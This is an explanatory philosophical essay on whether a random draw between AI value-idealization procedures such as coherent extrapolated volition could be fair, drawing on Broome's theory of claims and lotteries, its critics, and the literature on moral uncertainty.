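# Whether value-idealization procedures have claims that a fair lottery must honor

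## What is a value-idealization procedure, and why choose one by lot?

A value-idealization procedure is a method for working out, from the values people hold now, what they would value under better conditions, such as fuller information or longer reflection. Moral philosophers proposed the idea before AI researchers did. In the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, what is good for you depends, roughly, on what a better-informed version of you would want. An overview on the forum LessWrong lists these theories among the closest precursors of the versions now discussed in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. A very powerful AI needs some goal, and its builders could set that goal by running such a procedure instead of writing down a list of good things.

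Several procedures of this kind look defensible, and they can give different results. If nobody can show that one of them is right, drawing one at random may at least seem fair.

### Why not just ask people what they want?

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to distinguish a person's decision (box A) from what he called the person's volition (box B, which Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was). Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

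This is easy to accept when Fred lacks only one fact. It is harder to accept when Fred, a hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's telling, has to say what a superintelligent AI should do. He now lacks whole fields of knowledge and has never learned to ask some moral questions. People today may not be much better placed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the same proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks building the AI. If they had programmed in the values they actually held, they would have committed the future to glorious death in battle.

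A list of values also leaves things out. Yudkowsky thought that human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, and that an AI with a good copy of only ten would override the rest, for instance by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty.

There is also a political argument that people who disagree about what is good may still agree on a method for finding out, just as two physicists with rival figures for the mass of the electron can agree to let the evidence decide. Arbital adds that people agree on a method more easily before they know its results, because afterward everyone can see whose views the results favor.

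The obvious worry is paternalism, and Yudkowsky shares it when one person acts for another. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision stands. He thought an AI needed different precautions, because a machine that obediently carried out a disastrous wish would be killing the person who made the wish. Not everyone will accept that exception. Either way, the worry grows as a procedure moves further from the person as she is now, and procedures differ a good deal in how far they move.

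### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the main example of a value-idealization procedure designed for AI. The AI would predict what humans would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

Each clause changes something different. Knowing more corrects Fred's mistake about the box, and thinking faster gives him the conclusions he would have reached with another week of thought. The clause about the people we wish we were deals with desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred hates Steve and has talked himself into killing him, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would look back in horror if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Maturing together adds the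 influence of other people, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

The wishes come from everyone alive at the time. Arbital defends that boundary partly on the practical ground that living people can object to a project that ignores them, while the dead and other mammals cannot. Small children and people who have never heard of AI also count, because they will have to live in the resulting future and it would be shabby to leave them out for being powerless.

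CEV mostly avoids acting where people would go on disagreeing. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway machine, but they would still differ over pizza toppings, the AI prevents the deaths and leaves the toppings alone. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. It takes less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. The AI also gives less weight to wishes with what Yudkowsky called spread (the prediction scatters over several outcomes), muddle (the person's wishes contradict each other) or distance (the present person would struggle to recognize the result as her own). If hardly anything coheres, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, without the AI forcing an answer.

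Holding back doesn't help when two people have to share one outcome. In an example from Arbital, two people ask you for juice and you can carry only one kind. If no juice suits both, the article's advice is to pick one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and to "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". The article presents the coin toss as part of being helpful and does not argue that it is fair. This is about as close as the proposal comes to a lottery, and the toss decides between people rather than procedures.

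### Three choices inside one procedure

Anyone who wanted to build CEV, or a rival to it, would have to decide whose values to include, how to idealize each person's values, and how to combine the results.

A commenter on the Arbital article listed five answers to the question of whose values go in: every living person equally, every creature whose values one could plausibly extrapolate, people in proportion to their present influence, every human who has ever lived, and the people of future generations. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) objects that the usual definition of alignment refers to human values without specifying whose. He distinguishes the question of whose interests count from the question of whether a system's formal objective captures what those people want, and a system can do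 well on one and badly on the other.

Procedures can differ just as much in how they idealize each person. A procedure could add only facts, or it could add years of reflection, alone or with others, or change the person's character in directions she would welcome. The order of the steps may also matter, and Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI try a different order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent.

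Then someone has to combine the results. One way is to count how many people favor each option. Another is to weight wishes by their strength and clarity, as CEV does. Yudkowsky was not settled on this, and later in the same paper he demoted his rules about coherence to something that people might adopt at a further stage. A third way is bargaining. In Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates use up a limited stock of influence on the decisions they care about most. Bargaining also needs a rule for what happens if talks fail, and in Bostrom's original version each delegate then has a chance of being randomly chosen as dictator.

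In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky, crediting Thomas Cederborg, argued against that starting point. Suppose one person in a hundred wants hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If each of the other 99 would create a heaven worth 1, the draw has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Because that is worse than nothing, the person who wants hell can demand almost the whole future in return for calling off the draw. Anyone planning a lottery should therefore check every possible outcome before holding it.

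Three plausible options at each of the three steps would already give 27 procedures. Many would fail some reasonable test, and Yudkowsky set strict ones. Under his rules, builders may try a few definitions of what humanity wants, but only to find one that gives a coherent answer, and they should settle for good enough. A "Last Judge", who can say only yes or no, may have to check that the answer makes sense. Searching the acceptable definitions for the one that suits the searcher best would be gerrymandering. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he put at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). More than one procedure could still pass these tests. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any that gave people a good place to live.

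AI developers today set their targets by publishing documents, not by drawing lots. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training and expects to revise it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of its equivalent document, organized around five values that begin with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI is wary of idealizing people without asking them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an instruction for the model to help users reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made.

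### A hundred people, three procedures, and Mara

Suppose three procedures, A, B and C, have passed every reasonable test. Each covers the same hundred people, uses true information, gives a coherent answer, and recommends nothing that a sensible judge would veto. An AI is about to plan how these people will use a large territory, and it can follow only one result. A's result is a plan for cities, B's is a plan for small farms, and C's leaves most of the land wild.

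Here, a procedure *favors* a person when its result gives effect to that person's values. Of the hundred people, A favors 60, B favors 30 and C favors 10. No two procedures favor the same person, so whichever one the AI follows, everyone it doesn't favor loses out.

Suppose for simplicity that each of the hundred people's idealized values are the same under all three procedures, and that everyone has equal stakes. For these people, the procedures then differ only in how they combine those values. A might give one vote to each person, B one to each moral tradition, and C one to each generation. If the 60 all belong to one tradition and one generation, they can win under A but lose under B and C.

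Mara is the hundred-and-first person and isn't counted in those totals. Her idealized values do depend on the procedure. Procedure A gives her only more facts, after which she would want the cities. B adds long reflection alone, after which she would want the farms. C has her reflect with others instead, after which she would want the land left wild. So each procedure favors the version of Mara it would produce, and a different result would disappoint that version.

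One proposal is to draw A, B or C at random. No test ranks one procedure above the others, and anyone who chose directly could pick the one that suited them, which is the gerrymandering that worried Yudkowsky. A random draw takes that power away. It does not determine the odds, which might be a third each, or 60%, 30% and 10%, or something else.

Few publications discuss this proposal directly, and none seems to address in these terms whether the draw would be fair. The relevant arguments come from philosophical work on lotteries and moral uncertainty (how to act when you are unsure which moral view is correct) and from work on AI alignment. How they apply to A, B and C has to be inferred.

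The toss for the juice is fair to the two thirsty people who asked, because only one can have what he likes and it gives them the same chance. It is less clear whom a draw between procedures A, B and C would be fair to. On the philosopher John Broome's theory, a lottery is fair because it treats people's claims to a good in proportion to their strength, so the draw would need someone who has a claim. The claimants might be the procedures themselves, though that sounds odd. They might be the people each procedure favors, in which case 60 people stand behind A and it is hard to say where Mara fits in. Or nobody might have a claim, and then it is not obvious what calling the draw fair would add to calling it random.

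## What makes a lottery fair on Broome's account?

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when, if ever, fairness requires a random choice between people who want something that can't go to all of them. The question is puzzling because if you can work out who should have it, it seems you should just give it to that person, and if you can't, a lottery won't help you work it out. Broome argued that a utilitarian approach, which looks only at how much good each option does, can't adequately answer the question.

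The difficulty first came up in economics. John Harsanyi, one of the ideal-advisor theorists, had derived utilitarianism from a few axioms about rational choice, and in 1967 Peter Diamond objected to one of their consequences. Suppose that giving a kidney to Ann has a value of 10, and so does giving it to Bryant. A coin toss between them is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, no better than giving the kidney straight to Ann. Most people feel that the toss is better because it is fair. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* presents Broome's theory as an explanation of that feeling.

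Broome's explanation does not depend on anyone's ignorance. On Piller's account of it, an expert who understood fairness and knew all about Ann and Bryant would still hold a lottery if their claims were equal. The proposed draw between procedures A, B and C starts from ignorance, which on Broome's theory is not enough to make it fair.

### Reasons and claims

In an example from Broome, which Hooker (2005) discusses in detail in *Fairness*, an officer has to send one soldier on a mission that will probably kill her. The candidates are alike, except that one has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed, though she is no more likely to come back. The good being distributed is staying behind. The officer has a strong reason to send the talented soldier, because the mission matters. But Broome thinks her claim to stay behind is as strong as anyone else's, because her talent doesn't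 reduce what the officer owes her.

Broome defines claims as the reasons why a person should have a good that are duties owed to that person. The overall benefit of giving her the good is usually a reason of another kind.

Needing something does not always give you a claim to it. Piller imagines needing an onion for dinner. A neighbor he has helped might owe him one, but very few other people do, although their onions would do him just as much good. Broome has no complete theory of what turns a need into a claim. He mentions needs, rights such as property rights or a right to life, and debts of gratitude as sources of claims. Hooker finds desert and contracts elsewhere in Broome's work. Broome also considered whether everyone has an equal claim to good in general, but he doubted it and thought people's claims might instead be to what they need or to the resources for building a life.

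The strength of a claim can depend on what it is a claim to. Suppose a young patient and an old one both need a scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger. If sick people have a claim only to medical attention, the difference in age may not matter. Broome's theory does not settle which of these is right, and Piller counts this as one of several places where applying the theory requires further moral judgments.

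Hooker doubts that claims are as clearly distinct from other reasons as Broome needs them to be. The philosopher William Godwin held that people have a right to whatever would do more good in their hands than in anyone else's. If he was right, we owe it to people to do the most good, and being owed to someone no longer distinguishes claims from other reasons. Hooker does not think this is devastating. Contrary to Godwin, the usual view is that you ought to help strangers in general, but no particular stranger has a right to your help.

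Broome and Hooker also disagree about rights that normally hold whatever the benefits of violating them, such as a patient's right that surgeons not take his liver to save someone else. Broome treats these rights as matters of justice and reserves fairness for less absolute claims. Hooker thinks that taking the liver is unfair as well as unjust. We don't need to settle this disagreement for A, B and C, because a sensible judge would not veto any of their recommendations.

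### Why giving the good to nobody is fair

According to Broome, claims create two separate requirements. People should get what they have a claim to, and they should get it in proportion to the strength of their claims. He treats only the second as a matter of fairness.

When claims are equal, satisfying them proportionally means satisfying them equally. Piller describes a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, but not all three, where all three have equally strong claims. Whichever option she chooses, she satisfies some claims and leaves equally strong ones unsatisfied, so the only perfectly fair option is to treat nobody.

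A doctor who treated none of her patients would be acting badly, but she would be fair in Broome's sense. Such fairness is a comparison between people, like being equally rich, and two people with empty bank accounts are equally rich. The doctor should still treat somebody, because the patients have claims that she ought to satisfy and treatment would do them good. Broome thinks that in doing so she acts unfairly but does what she ought to do.

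Hooker thinks this makes fairness too easy to achieve. Suppose you promised Jack and Jill £50 each, and you have the money but burn it. By Broome's standard you have treated them fairly, since each got none of what you owed them, and so the same fraction. His standard also counts you as fair if you owe Jack £50 and Jill £100, could pay both in full, and give them £25 and £50. Hooker would amend the theory so that fairness requires the *greatest possible* proportional satisfaction of claims, which would make both acts unfair. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, also criticizes Broome for leaving the satisfaction of claims out of fairness.

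Jill is owed twice as much money as Jack, but her claim need not be any stronger. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* measures claims in both ways, and argues that critics who measure only the amount miss this difference.

In reply to Hooker, Piller imagines marking his students' essays by throwing dice. Every student can complain that he has not marked the work properly. Now suppose he marks one essay carefully, gives it a poor grade, and throws dice for the rest. That student has a different complaint, that everyone else got a chance of a lucky throw and he didn't. We need a word for what is wrong in his case, and Broome uses "unfair". Piller also tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten.

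Everyone in this dispute thinks burning the money was wrong. They disagree about whether to call it unfair, and ordinary English allows either answer. Broome's comparative sense is the useful one for thinking about lotteries, because tossing a coin for a kidney does not produce a second kidney. If the toss improves anything, it improves how Ann's treatment compares with Bryant's.

### Why a lottery is second best

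Ann and Bryant have equal claims to one kidney. The hospital could let the kidney go to waste, toss a coin, or simply give it to Ann. On Piller's reading of Broome, the hospital treats them in two relevant ways. It gives each of them some chance of the kidney, and it gives or doesn't give each of them the kidney itself.

| What the hospital does | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? | Does anyone benefit? |
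|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the kidney | Yes (none) | Yes (none) | No |
| Tosses a fair coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives it straight to Ann | No | No | Yes |

The coin toss is fairer than giving the kidney to Ann and less fair than wasting it. The hospital should still toss the coin, because the good a kidney does outweighs the unfairness of an unequal outcome. So when Broome calls a lottery fair, he means that it is the fairest way to give out a good that someone ought to receive.

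Sometimes the benefit of a good doesn't justify the unfairness of giving it to only some people. Piller gives the example of children who can't agree on a Sunday outing. Their parents offer to draw lots, but the children would rather stay at home than watch a brother or sister win. On Broome's theory, staying at home is fairer, and an outing is a small enough benefit that fairness might outweigh it. Two competing firms might likewise prefer that neither receive a public resource that would go to only one of them. Piller stresses that Broome has no algorithm for these cases and that we have to judge each one on its merits.

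The general good can also override the lottery itself. In the mission case, Broome says that fairness calls for giving every soldier an equal chance of staying behind, but he accepts that success may be important enough to send the talented one anyway. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, similarly held that tossing a coin between saving five people and saving one is fair, but that you should save the five anyway. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, analyzed how the two aims conflict in medical rationing. In one example, two patients would each live another twenty years if treated, one of them with a permanent disability. Even if twenty years without the disability is a greater benefit, he thought that a policy of always choosing the able-bodied patient would be unfair to disabled people.

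Hooker is not sure that fairness requires a lottery here either. The disabled patient has probably had the harder life so far, so if fairness means giving priority to people who are worse off, it favors treating her. Fairness would then not require a coin toss, which would only be a way to avoid choosing between fairness and total benefit. This is a reasonable reply to the example, but it depends on treating the two claims as unequal. When claims are equal and the good is indivisible, Hooker agrees with Broome that fairness requires a lottery.

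### Does a chance stand in for the good?

Broome wrote in 1990 that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Philosophers have read the phrase in two ways.

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Peter Stone took Broome to mean that when there isn't enough of a good to go round, a chance replaces it, so that everyone gets an equal expected amount. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had said something similar in 1988, that a lottery can divide a kidney "probabilistically" by giving two people half a chance each.

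Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, also reads Broome this way, and argues that the idea doesn't work. Suppose you and a stranger are both drowning and the rescuer can reach only one of you. She could toss a coin, or she could save whoever is named on a piece of paper written earlier, which as far as you can tell is equally likely to name either of you. Henning thinks you wouldn't pay anything to have her toss the coin if all you care about is being saved, because your prospects are the same either way. If a chance in a lottery were a benefit in its own right, the coin would offer you a 50% prospect of survival plus the chance itself, which counts the same thing twice.

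Henning has another example for people who reply that everyone prefers a chance to no chance. Suppose several hungry people have one can of food, and the procedure is to give everyone a can opener before deciding who gets the can. You should take your opener, but it would be cruel to tell the people who end up without food that at least they each got one. Something can be worth having within a procedure without making that procedure better than the alternatives, and Henning thinks this is true of chances. He also points out that being "half saved" is not being saved at all. Once you have lost the toss, your earlier 50% chance does nothing for you.

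Piller thinks these arguments don't undermine Broome's account, because it never needed chances to be goods. On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, but not Bryant's claim to the kidney. If Bryant loses, his claim is unmet, and the hospital can say only that it treated him as Ann's equal in one respect.

Broome's 1990 wording does not fully support Piller. Broome wrote that a lottery is partly fair only if having a chance "counts as a surrogate satisfaction of her claim", and Piller has to say that Broome used the phrase in two senses within a few lines. But the rest of the theory fits Piller's reading better. If an equal chance really stood in for the good, an equal lottery would leave nothing to complain about, yet Broome insists that some unfairness remains. In his 1984 paper he explained this by saying that "the treatment is not perfectly equal".

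Piller's reading leaves open why equal chances make an allocation fairer. The hungry people with can openers were also treated equally in one respect, but this did not make the allocation fairer. Piller says only that chances are a relevant way of treating people. Presumably they are relevant because a chance of a kidney affects whether you get the kidney. If so, a chance matters only to someone for whom getting the good matters, and a lottery therefore needs people to receive the good. This holds whether the chance is a substitute for the good or a way of being treated as an equal.

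### Weighting the chances

Broome's general rule also covers unequal claims. It says that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", though he warned against taking "proportion" too precisely. Equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more, and weaker claims still require some.

If the good is divisible, this is simple enough. Two people with equal claims to some grain get half each. When nobody can divide the good, Broome suggests a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule as a formula. In simpler notation, if *s* stands for the strength of a claim and there are *n* claimants, then

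chance of person *i* = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Suppose Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's. If we give her claim a strength of 2 and his a strength of 1, her chance is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds, and his is 1 ÷ (2 + 1), or one-third. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same chances, because only the ratio matters.

Someone with no claim has a strength of zero and so gets no chance, however much she might enjoy winning. If nobody has a claim, the formula divides zero by zero, which leaves everyone's odds undefined rather than equal. Anyone who wants equal odds in such a case needs another reason for them.

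### A life against a little finger

Hooker accepts lotteries between equal claims but finds weighted ones "highly implausible". In his example, one person needs a dose of medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and the dose won't work if it is split. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, he says, Broome would hold a lottery that gives the first person 999 chances in 1,000 and the second person one. If a thousand hospitals held that lottery, on average one patient would die so that another could keep a finger. Hooker asks why we should take any such risk, when simply giving the medicine to the person who would die without it seems completely fair.

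He also has a rival explanation of why ordinary lotteries are fair. When people have equal claims and an equal division is impossible or its drawbacks are too great, equal chances are the best substitute for equal shares. This explains why the coin toss between Ann and Bryant is fair without requiring a lottery between a life and a finger.

Piller thinks the example is badly chosen, because saving a life does far more good than saving a finger, and on Broome's theory the greater good can override fairness. A test of what fairness requires should offer a prize worth the same to both people. So he imagines two colleagues who finish a job early, which lets one of them go home. If one did nine-tenths of the work, Piller shares Hooker's feeling that it would be unfair if a lottery sent the other one home. If one did 51% and the other 49%, a weighted lottery seems like a good idea to him.

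He also replies that Broome's theory allows for both reactions. Giving the afternoon off to the harder worker without a lottery is unfair to the colleague, who had some claim and got no chance. A lottery risks a different unfairness, since the person with the weaker claim might win, and someone has to judge which unfairness is worse.

Piller offers no formula for this, but a rough calculation shows how the balance shifts. We can score an unfair outcome by the share of the total claim that goes unmet, and the denial of a chance by the size of the chance the person should have had. When the claims are 51 to 49, the direct award denies a chance of 0.49 and leaves a claim of 0.49 unmet. The lottery denies no chance and leaves 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.50, unmet on average. It therefore makes the outcome worse by only 0.01 and avoids a loss of 0.49. When the claims are 90 to 10, the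 direct award denies a chance of only 0.10 and leaves 0.10 unmet, while the lottery leaves 0.18 unmet on average. The lottery is still slightly better, because it makes the outcome worse by 0.08 and avoids a loss of 0.10. But anyone who thinks unfair outcomes matter 1.5 times as much as lost chances should give the afternoon to the harder worker.

Hooker's own view has trouble when claims are nearly equal. If the stronger claim should always win, a person slightly less needy than her rival gets no chance, which Broome found hard to believe. He also argued that if lotteries were right only for exact ties, the smallest difference between two claims would outweigh the fairness of a lottery, and that fairness matters more than that.

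The defense works, but it gives the weighted lottery a smaller role than the formula suggests. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when the claims are of similar strength, and he quotes Broome recommending a lottery when fairness is important and the claims are "equal or roughly equal". The formula gives the odds a lottery should have, but it doesn't determine whether to hold one, which becomes harder to decide as the claims become less equal.

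### Can anyone measure the strength of a claim?

Suppose the medicine would save either Ann's life or Charles's arm. Charles's claim is weaker than Ann's, but stronger than it would be if he stood to lose only a finger. To weight a lottery between them, we would need to know how much these claims differ in strength. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights. Since fairness can't demand the impossible, they conclude that it doesn't demand proportional satisfaction. They add that Broome has ruled out the methods that might have helped, which Sharadin identifies as appeals to authorities and to fixed rules.

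Sharadin answers that Broome's account doesn't require anyone to know the absolute strength of any claim. If Ann and Amy will each die without the medicine, their claims are equal, and each should have a 50% chance whatever number we attach to a life. Nor do we need absolute strengths when we can say that one claim is, for instance, twice as strong as another.

That still leaves the arm and the finger. Here Sharadin distinguishes what fairness requires from the conditions under which people can comply with it. He compares this to a standard account of rational belief, on which you should revise your confidence by an exact mathematical rule when you get new evidence. To follow the rule, you would need to know exactly how confident you were beforehand, and hardly anyone does. We usually look for a workable approximation rather than conclude that the rule is wrong, and Sharadin thinks we could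 do the same with claims.

Piller also points out that the problem of measuring claims isn't special to lotteries. If Ann and Bryant have unequal claims to a pile of grain, nobody thinks the stronger claimant should take all of it, so even someone who shares Hooker's view of indivisible goods has to estimate how strong the claims are. He adds that measuring is sometimes easy. If one colleague worked nine hours on the job and the other worked one, we know the ratio. As for the methods that Broome supposedly ruled out, Piller says that Broome's theory doesn't require experts to assess claims, and that Broome never denied such experts could exist.

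Piller has a practical suggestion for people who think that any comparison between losing an arm and losing a finger must be rough. He would put the stronger claim's share somewhere between about 75% and 98%, draw a number at random from that range, and then hold a lottery at those odds. But if every number in the range is equally likely, the person about to lose an arm has an overall chance of 86.5%, just as if someone had chosen that figure at the start. A range with a different midpoint would give a different overall chance.

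So Sharadin is right that Kirkpatrick and Eastwood have not refuted the requirement of proportion. But their objection does show that the requirement leaves a lot of work to whoever sets the odds, because a lottery needs numerical odds and calling one claim "much stronger" than another doesn't specify them.

### Who counts as a claimant?

Broome's definition of a claim and his reasons for using lotteries suggest four conditions for deciding who has a claim that a lottery should honor, though he did not list them himself.

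1. There must be someone to whom others can owe a duty. The officer has a reason to care about the success of the mission, but she owes nothing to the mission itself.
2. There must be a good that this person would receive. Otherwise there is nothing for her to have a claim to, and a chance of winning would be a chance of nothing.
3. The claim needs a source, such as a need, a promise, a right or a debt of gratitude. Wanting the good, or being likely to benefit from it, is not enough, as the onion shows.
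4. There must be rivals with claims to the same good, and it must be impossible to satisfy them all. A person without rivals can still have a claim, but then the thing to do is satisfy it, and nobody needs to draw lots.

The example of the two thirsty people in the Arbital article shows how the conditions work. Both are people, each would get a drink he likes if he won the coin toss, and you can carry only one kind of juice. If you had promised to bring each of them something he liked, both would have a claim and the toss would be fair in Broome's sense. If you had promised nothing and were only being kind, it is harder to say what either could claim from you, although the toss would look the same.

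## Can a procedure or a moral view have a claim?

Procedures A, B and C clearly meet only the last of the four conditions, that they are rivals. This may be part of why drawing lots between them looks so much like tossing a coin to decide who gets a kidney. The other three conditions are harder to meet. The builders would have to owe something to a procedure, being selected would have to be good for it, and something such as a promise or a need would have to give it a claim.

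### What can we owe something to?

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, asked what kinds of thing can have rights. He wasn't discussing Broome's claims, but he defined a right as a claim to something and against someone that the law or an enlightened conscience would recognize. If his reasons show that a thing can't have rights, it is hard to see how anyone could owe it a duty in Broome's sense.

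One of Feinberg's examples is the Taj Mahal. Its custodians have a duty to keep it in good repair, because people would lose something valuable if it decayed. But they don't owe this to the building. It has no wishes or aims and isn't growing toward anything, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Feinberg thought we can also have duties *regarding* rocks and lawns without having duties *to* them.

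He concluded that the beings who can have rights are exactly those who have, or can have, interests. He gave two reasons for this "interest principle". First, a rights holder must be capable of being represented, and no one can represent a being that has no interests. Second, a rights holder must be able to benefit, and only a being with a good of its own can benefit.

The principle doesn't require claimants to speak for themselves. Babies have legal rights, and if a trustee embezzles money that a will left for a dog, another person can press the dog's case. So procedure A's inability to ask for anything doesn't count against it. But a lawyer for procedure A would have nothing to argue on its behalf. If she pointed out that A's result suits 60 of the hundred people, she would be speaking for the 60. She might say that A needs better data, but Feinberg distinguished two senses of "need", and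 A needs data only in the sense that a car needs oil. The car won't run without oil, but running out isn't bad for the car.

Feinberg thought that interests are made up of desires and that desires require something like belief, so he denied that trees have interests. Many people disagree with him about trees, and some philosophers base rights on the ability to choose rather than on interests. But a method for working out what people would want has no claim on either view, because it has no health, as a tree does, and makes no choices of its own. The one serious exception is that running a procedure in enough detail might create minds, and any claims would then belong to those minds.

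### Banks, elephants and methods

Things without feelings can have claims. We owe money to banks, states have a right to collect taxes, and churches and clubs can own property. If something as abstract as a bank can have claims, perhaps a procedure can too.

Feinberg accepted that institutions have rights, but he traced those rights back to people. An institution's charter or bylaws set up offices, which people fill. When a state has a right to tax, certain officials have a right to demand the money. A country's interests are the interests of its members, so we don't have to believe in a "superperson" called the State. A species is different, because it is only a collection of similar things. Individual elephants can have interests, but Feinberg denied that the species elephant can. He thought that we owe any duty to save a species to future human beings.

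His account of institutions may be too simple. All of a bank's staff and shareholders might change between a loan and its repayment, and the borrower would still owe the bank the money. So the bank itself may be the creditor, with interests that outlast those of any particular members. But a bank is a plausible creditor because it can act through its officers, who can lend money, sue for it or forgive the debt. Procedure A has no officer who could forgive a debt owed to it.

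Procedures do have rules, and CEV's are quite elaborate. But a bank's rules give jobs to people, while CEV's describe a calculation. In this respect a procedure is more like a voting system. If a country replaces proportional representation with winner-takes-all elections, the small parties and their voters may have a grievance, but proportional representation itself doesn't.

The people who designed the procedures could have claims. Suppose separate teams designed A, B and C, and the project promised each team that its procedure would go into the draw. That promise gives each team a claim. If B's chief designer dies the week before the draw, Feinberg would say the project still owes it to her to keep its promise, because some of our interests survive us. But the teams could release the project from its promise, and then this reason for holding a draw would disappear. It would also be odd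 if the future of a hundred people depended on what the project owed its research staff.

### Can you be unfair to a moral theory?

The literature on moral uncertainty offers a better case for fairness to views. Philosophers in that field talk about fair competition among theories, giving each theory an equal say, and each theory's fair share of a person's resources. Moral theories, like procedures, are not people, so if we should take this talk literally, procedures might have claims after all.

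Suppose you are unsure which of two moral theories is right. You could score each option on each theory, weight the scores by your *credence* in the theory (how confident you are that it is true), and choose the option with the highest average. But the theories have no common unit. One theory's scores might run from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 100, but that wouldn't mean that more is at stake on the second.

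In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each choice, the principle treats the theories' best available options as equally right, and does the same for their worst. If all the options are equally right on some theory, they all count as maximally right on that theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the principle with three options and two theories, each with a credence of 50%. The last two columns show how the averages change.

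| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2, original scores | Theory 2, rescaled | Average, original scores | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 9 |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

On the original scores, Z wins narrowly because Theory 2's scores are larger. After rescaling, Y wins easily because it is nearly the best option on both theories. Lockhart defended the principle as one of "fair competition among moral theories" and compared it to counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voters feel.

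Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, raised four objections. One is that the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Adding an option W to the table that scores −90 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2 gives Theory 1 a range of 100 points, so its rescaled scores for X, Y and Z become 10, 9.9 and 9. The averages are then 5 for X, 9.45 for Y and 9.5 for Z, so Z overtakes Y even though nobody would choose W.

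Sepielli also argued that the principle compares the same two theories inconsistently from one situation to the next, and that following it can lead you to a worse course of action when a better one was available. Finally, he objected that the principle is arbitrary, because Lockhart could just as well have fixed the best and average options instead of the best and worst. In his earlier *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006), Sepielli had complained that the principle treats theories equally even when one has much more at stake than another.

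A simpler objection, which matters most for procedures, is one that MacAskill and colleagues attribute to Sepielli: fairness concerns how we treat people, so you can't be unfair to a theory. Someone might loosely call it unfair to Kantianism if you have too little confidence in Kant's ethics, but you don't wrong Kantianism if it loses when you add up the scores.

MacAskill and colleagues accept this as an objection to using Lockhart's principle to discover how two theories compare. They still think something like the principle makes sense when there is no fact about how the theories compare. Take total utilitarianism, on which we should maximize the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, on which we should maximize well-being per person. If we line up the two theories by their scores for a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will decide almost everything in a world of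 billions, whereas if we line them up by their scores for an unimaginably large population, average utilitarianism will. Either choice favors one theory, but MacAskill and colleagues want each theory's influence to depend only on how likely it is to be true, which they call giving the theories "equal say".

They argue that Lockhart's principle fails by this standard. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could lie to save her family. If we apply Lockhart's principle across all possible decisions, one lie counts as much on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony does on the utilitarian one. Under the principle, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

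The absolutist theory gains its influence by classing nearly every option as either permitted or forbidden. A theory that scores 50 options at 0 and 50 at 10 has a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) of 5. A theory that scores one option at 0, one at 10 and the other 98 at 5 has the same range but a standard deviation of only about 0.7. MacAskill and colleagues would rescale theories so that their standard deviations match, which they call variance voting. They rely on two results that Owen Cotton-Barratt proved in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. He proved that variance voting is the only method that gives theories an equal say, under either of two precise definitions of "equal say".

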